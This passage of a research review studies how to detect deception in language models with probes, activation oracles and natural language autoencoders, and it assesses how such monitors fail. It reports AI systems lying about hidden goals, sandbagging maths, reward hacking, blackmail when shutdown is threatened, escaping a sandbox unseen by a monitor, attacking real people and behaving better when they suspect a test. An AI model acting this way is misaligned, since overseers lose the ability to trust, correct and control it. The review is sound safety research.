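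Other tests concerned deception that the visible text doesn't reveal. For these, the researchers removed the chain of thought before the probe read the conversation. In one test, they asked models from Chinese developers about politically sensitive subjects. This was the only one of these tests in which no experimenter had prompted or planted the falsehood. In models with at least 9 billion parameters, every type of probe separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. That is impressive, but the test kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, and discarded the other 81% to 92%.

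The hardest test used eight organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, all built on Qwen3.6 27B. When the researchers asked about these goals, each organism falsely denied having its own and truthfully denied having the others'. They compared the transformer probe with a much simpler measure, how strongly the model favored "No" over "Yes" when asked whether it had told the truth. The last two columns show results at a 2% false-alarm rate.

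| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Lies caught by the probe | Lies caught by the model's own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Believes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
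| Believes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The median is 40% for the probe and 39% for the model's own preference. So on these organisms, a large probe reading six layers did no better overall than asking the model and looking at the probabilities of its reply. The two often caught different lies, which is a reason to use both.

The low score on maths may not be entirely due to the probe. When the conversation already contained an example of the organism failing a maths question, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until something brings it up. The organism that promotes a cloud company is a clearer example, because it does so only when the prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. For users of the free tier, the probe flagged only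 2% of its denials, which is arguably right, since the model has no such goal to hide there. An auditor who never tried the enterprise setting would therefore miss the goal.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic has used written explanations of activations in its audits of Claude. The oracle received activations from all 64 layers at every token and caught a median of 43% of the lies. It did far better than the probe on the two organisms with beliefs about gender, but as poorly as the probe on maths.

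### Why the results differ

Cooney and colleagues found that their probes barely worked on trained lying, while Hollinsworth and colleagues call theirs highly effective, even though the two groups used many of the same model organisms.

Much of this is a difference in scoring. A probe that catches 40% of lies with 2% false alarms has a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.98}{2} = 0.69$$

The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold on the organism's own honest answers, which is easier than setting it on unrelated chat. By this measure, the newer probe is only slightly ahead.

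The newer probe does better than Did-You-Lie on AUROC, with a median of 0.94 against 0.75 in a comparison that left the chain of thought in. Simple linear probes trained on FIBS, each reading one layer at one token, had medians from 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers. Compared with the best single layer, which nobody would know in advance, the newer probe's wider view and greater capacity account for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap. The rest could come from the training data, the questions or the choice of organisms, whose effects Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate.

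Location therefore helped somewhat. Choosing a better layer raised a simple probe's score by up to 0.12. But the probe that read all six layers scored about 0.09 higher than the best single-layer probe and did not require choosing a layer.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) looks even more encouraging, though it concerns a different behaviour. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, compared average activations on simple artificial programs and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. The web texts that most strongly activated this direction were about cheating and people gaming measures. Probes based on this kind of signal caught hacks that a judge reading the chain of thought missed.

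A researcher can often check for a reward hack by comparing what the model did with the task, but a lie about a hidden goal depends on a belief that nobody can observe. A model can also hack a test openly, without deceiving anyone, so the direction may track the idea of gaming a test more than any intention to mislead. Goodfire's result is good evidence that activations can reveal cheating, but it doesn't show whether they can reveal what a model believes about itself.

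The hacks were also common. Goodfire found them in 50% to 96% of runs in three of the most capable open models, which makes detection much easier than it would be for a rare behaviour.

### When deception is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose an assistant writes a million replies a day and 100 of them are deceptive. If a detector catches a share $r$ of deceptive replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest ones, and a share $p$ of all replies are deceptive, then the share of its alarms that are real is

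$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is 0.0001. The table applies the detection rates given above to this invented case.

| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe, as first reported (96% caught, 1% false) | 96 | 9,999 | 1 in 105 |
| 2025 probe, threshold corrected (73.2%, 1%) | 73 | 9,999 | 1 in 138 |
| FIBS probe, median organism (40%, 2%) | 40 | 19,998 | 1 in 501 |

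A person who checked every alarm from the corrected probe would read 10,072 replies to find 73 lies. The correction makes the probe miss 23 more lies a day, but the false alarms are the bigger burden, and they depend almost entirely on $f$. For even two in five alarms to be real, the probe would need a false alarm rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of its current rate, while still catching the same share of lies. If half of all replies were deceptive, as in the least affected of Goodfire's tests, the same corrected probe's alarms would be right almost 99% of the time.

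The 1% false alarm rate is probably optimistic too. It comes from ordinary chat, and the 2025 probe flagged honest replies far more often when the conversation touched on deception, as it often would with an assistant for auditors or divorce lawyers. False alarms also add up for agents, which take many steps. At 1% per step, an honest run of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. In practice the errors would tend to cluster in a few runs, which would lower that chance.

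One remedy is to use the probe, which needs little compute, to choose which replies a slower judge reads. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the honest replies it received and recognised 80% of the lies, a person would see about 100 false alarms and 59 actual lies. This assumes that the probe and the judge make unrelated mistakes, but both might well misjudge a piece of fiction.

Auditing can tolerate a weaker detector, because an auditor can ask one model many questions about the same suspicion. With 50 questions, the median FIBS probe would flag about 20 false denials from a model that had the goal, and about one honest denial from a model that didn't. A detector that is useless for monitoring a million replies a day can therefore be quite informative about a single model. But the auditor has to suspect the right goal first. On the maths organism, she would also see only two or three flags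 instead of 20, which is hard to distinguish from the one she would expect from a model without the goal.

### Testing an alarm and acting on it

None of these detectors provides a way to check whether its alarms are correct. The employee who confessed to exaggerating scored as high as a liar, and nobody could tell from the score that the probe was wrong. A causal location, meaning a set of components that the model needs in order to deceive, could help with this.

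The overseer could rerun each flagged prompt with those components switched off and compare the two replies. In another of the 2025 role-plays, a student who had handed in an assignment late because of poor time management blamed a family emergency. If the second reply admitted to poor time management instead, the alarm would appear correct. The employee's confession should be much the same in both replies.

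Even an imperfect test would help. Suppose switching off the components changed the substance of 60% of the deceptive replies and 5% of the honest ones. If an overseer kept only the alarms on replies that changed, the corrected probe's 10,072 alarms would fall to about 44 real and 500 false ones, so 1 in 12 would be real instead of 1 in 138. These two rates are invented, and the overseer would have to measure them on replies whose honesty she already knew.

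She would also need to run the same test on random components. Luikham's random directions turned about a third of fabricated replies honest, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence that the chosen components were responsible. An unchanged answer wouldn't show that the model was honest, because other components may compensate or the lie may depend on different ones. For now, the test is most plausible for instructed lies, such as those included in a company's own prompt, since intervening on 12 heads in *Can LLMs Lie?* stopped lies of that kind without copying activations from an honest run.

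An overseer who knows where deception arises could also intervene there after the monitor flags a reply, but she has other options. She can block the reply or ask for a new one. She can also steer the model at every layer, as Li and colleagues did with some success, without knowing where the deception came from.

Knowing the location would let her make a smaller edit. In the example above, 9,999 of the 10,072 replies that set off the alarm are honest, and an edit to every layer may spoil some of them. If switching off a few heads left honest replies intact, the software could apply that edit to every flagged reply without waiting for a person, and a false alarm would require one extra run of the model.

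## Do findings from medium-sized models hold for the largest ones?

Researchers have altered components they had located and measured the effect on lying or sycophancy in models with up to about 70 billion parameters, counting only models whose size is public. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters. The results would carry over only if larger models used the same mechanism, it took up a similar share of the network, and probes could still detect its signal.

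### Mechanism, share and signal

The best evidence for a common mechanism is the study that found the same three stages in 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The largest of these is about 47 times the size of the smallest, but Kimi K3 is larger than the largest by nearly the same factor. The study also covered only lies told on request, and a larger model that plans its own lies may use a different mechanism.

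The share of the network is harder to extrapolate. Zeroing 12 of 1,024 heads stopped instructed lies in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and patching 46 of 5,120 restored most true answers in a 70-billion-parameter one. Both are about 1% of the heads. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama, 1% would be about 160 heads. The search that added one head at a time took about 12,000 tests in the smallest model. Here it would take

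$$\sum_{i=0}^{159} (16{,}128 - i) \approx 2.6 \text{ million}$$

Each test would also take about 50 times as much computation, so the whole search would take more than 10,000 times as much. If 12 heads were still enough, the search would take about 800 times as much.

Larger models may also have more backup components, as Pandey's comparison of Mistral 7B with two larger Llamas suggested. If that pattern continues, switching components off will work less well in the largest models, even if the same kinds of attention heads are involved in deception.

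The signal is the easiest to check, since a probe needs only saved activations and some labels.

### Probes on models of up to 405 billion parameters

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, report that their FIBS probes improve as the underlying model grows. On agents with secret orders, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of tasks. The best language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, and cost far more to run.

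One of the agents ran on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is well above the medium range. But only about 17 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, so it uses about as much computation per token as a medium-sized model. The agent was also following secret orders, so its misbehaviour was instructed. On the long BashArena runs, general questions about the agent's conduct set off false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. An overseer who didn't know what to expect would find it harder to choose the right question.

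Most of the FIBS training examples are also artificial. *SynthDeception* (2026), FAR.AI's follow-up from November, uses realistic agent scenarios from several domains to train new probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform as models get larger.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of size more cleanly, because the Llama models it used, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, run all their parameters on every token. A probe at the middle layer scored candidate replies during training. Replies it flagged went to a reliable but expensive reviewer, and the rest went to a cheap one that lies could fool. The researchers set the probe to flag 99% of the deceptive replies in the training data. After training, 34% of the smallest model's replies were deceptive ones that the probe missed, compared with 14%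 of the largest model's.

The trend is favourable, but 14% is still a lot for a detector that caught 99% of lies at the start. The probe's training data mattered more than the model's size. Among probes that caught 90% of lies, those trained on examples from the same task flagged 0.3% of honest replies in Llama 70B and 1.9% in Qwen 32B, while those trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% in Llama and 43% to 67% in Qwen. Similarly, the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested on 31 models were better at catching prompted lies in more capable models, but those that read activations did much worse on lies that came from training.

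### Turning an activation into words, and back

Only Anthropic can run such experiments on Claude, and its main new tool works differently from a probe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models that translate an activation into text and back:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers save its activation $h$ at one token in a middle-to-late layer.
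2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate of the original activation. The researchers cut this copy off after the layer that $h$ came from.

The error is the squared distance between the original and the estimate, averaged over many activations:

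$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{Reconstructor}(z) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns directly from the correct activation. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. It learns without labels for what activations mean, which matters for deception because reliable labels are scarce.

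Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, because they had never met an activation where a word should be. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on activations paired with summaries of the text that produced them. They report success as the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

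A description can score well without mentioning a lie. If the trace of a lie accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers the verbalizer's score by only 0.01. The objective also doesn't require the description to be true. Descriptions often get the theme right but invent details, for example by naming a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be correct, so the researchers look for repeated themes.

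### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. The model still answered one prompt in Russian after the researchers changed the word "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers also used the descriptions to find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Others could check this reading without trusting the autoencoders.

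Awareness of being tested is harder to verify. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from runs where Claude did not blackmail him called the situation a "constructed scenario", even when Claude had written nothing similar. Signs of unspoken awareness appeared in 16% of runs on a test of destructive coding actions, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified (a programming benchmark), and in under 1% of real conversations.

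Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements moved as expected. They did, and rewriting tests to make them more realistic lowered the measured awareness. This is decent support, but the verbalizer is itself a copy of Claude and might infer from an activation's content that a scene looks staged, even if the target model never did. A more realistic scene would make that inference less likely in either model, so the drop in measured awareness doesn't show which one made it.

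For the auditing benchmark, Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, so the correct answer was known. Auditing agents with the autoencoder identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the data that had instilled it. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder therefore raised the success rate more than fourfold, but agents using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

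The cost rules out constant monitoring. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means writing 3 million.

### Reading content without locating a mechanism

The autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one layer, which the researchers chose in advance. The description doesn't show which attention heads put the content there or whether later layers use it. In this respect the autoencoder is like a probe with a much larger vocabulary.

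Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in a description of its activations by editing the description. When Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to suggest "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time. They suggest that the other attempts may have failed because the plan matters more at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or did not survive reconstruction intact. The first two explanations concern where the plan is located in the model.

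Another Anthropic experiment, described in *Circuits Updates* (2026), shows more directly how knowing the connections between features can help. Two features in a Claude model both respond to the colour green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect on that answer. The second feature connected to later features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for green's code.

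The team then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and had it guess which feature in each group would change the model's answer. The score is the average rank given to the right feature, where 0 is perfect and random ordering gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activate each feature most, and 0.381 when it also saw the features' later connections. In a blackmail test that Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises and refuses, only one of several "desperation" features made it blackmail, and that feature's connections had suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. The results are preliminary and the gain is modest, but in this case information about mechanism helped researchers choose where to intervene in a production model.

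### Two statements from December 2026

Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. It now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

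One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of models before their release. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had predicted such a decline in *Loss of Oversight*, drawing on 25 expert interviews, and some of it has come faster than they expected.

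凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about 6 minutes. In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded unnoticed, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, and the 45% excludes those runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards off, and still considers monitoring useful.

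These results strengthen the case for reading activations, which exist whether or not a model writes anything down. But they don't show that internal monitors will detect what text monitors miss, and Lindsey lists evaluating such monitors as future work.

### When the model suspects a test

Almost all the evidence about deception in this field comes from staged situations. A tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

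Suspicion can distort a search for deception as well as a count of it. Suppose a model deceives in 30% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and in 5% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 80% of staged runs. A thousand staged runs would divide like this:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test | 40 | 760 |
| Takes it to be real | 60 | 140 |

The measured rate of deception is 10%, a third of the rate in real use. The model also suspects a test in 84% of the honest runs but only 40% of the deceptive ones, so the average difference in activations between the two sets partly reflects suspicion of a test. A probe built on that difference would tend to misclassify honest replies as lies in real use, where the model rarely suspects a test. Steering towards "honesty" might work in the laboratory partly by making the model behave as if someone were testing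 it.

Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing honest and deceptive runs in which the model is equally suspicious of being tested, but they would first have to measure that suspicion. Anthropic's internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

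*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the setting is a simulation.

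### Medium-sized models as a testing ground

One argument for studying medium-sized models is that their deception in staged scenarios may be less mixed with suspicion that the scenario is fake. Gemma 3 27B, for example, found the MASK scenarios more plausible than larger models did. Outsiders can also alter these models freely and repeat one another's experiments. Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test this frontier method in cases where they know the right answer. For instance, they could take a model organism that denies knowing the user's gender and check whether the autoencoder's descriptions mention the model's belief about it.

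However, medium-sized models may lack the abilities that make deception dangerous. If a lie takes as much silent planning as a 40-minute mathematics problem, a model that can't do that planning won't contain the mechanism researchers are looking for. Failures don't reliably carry over to larger models either. The steering that failed in Nyoma's small Qwen might have worked in a larger model, and a probe that is too weak at 8 billion parameters may be good enough at 400 billion.

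Medium-sized models are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting where a frontier model's deception will be. Researchers can use little compute at 8 billion parameters to test whether changing selected attention heads works better than changing random ones, or whether editing the model works better than adding a sentence to the prompt. These tests are worth repeating at a few larger sizes, and the three sizes of Llama 3.1 would suit this. Researchers could screen the heads in each version with attribution patching, zero the best candidates, and check whether zeroing a small set still stops instructed lies in the largest model.
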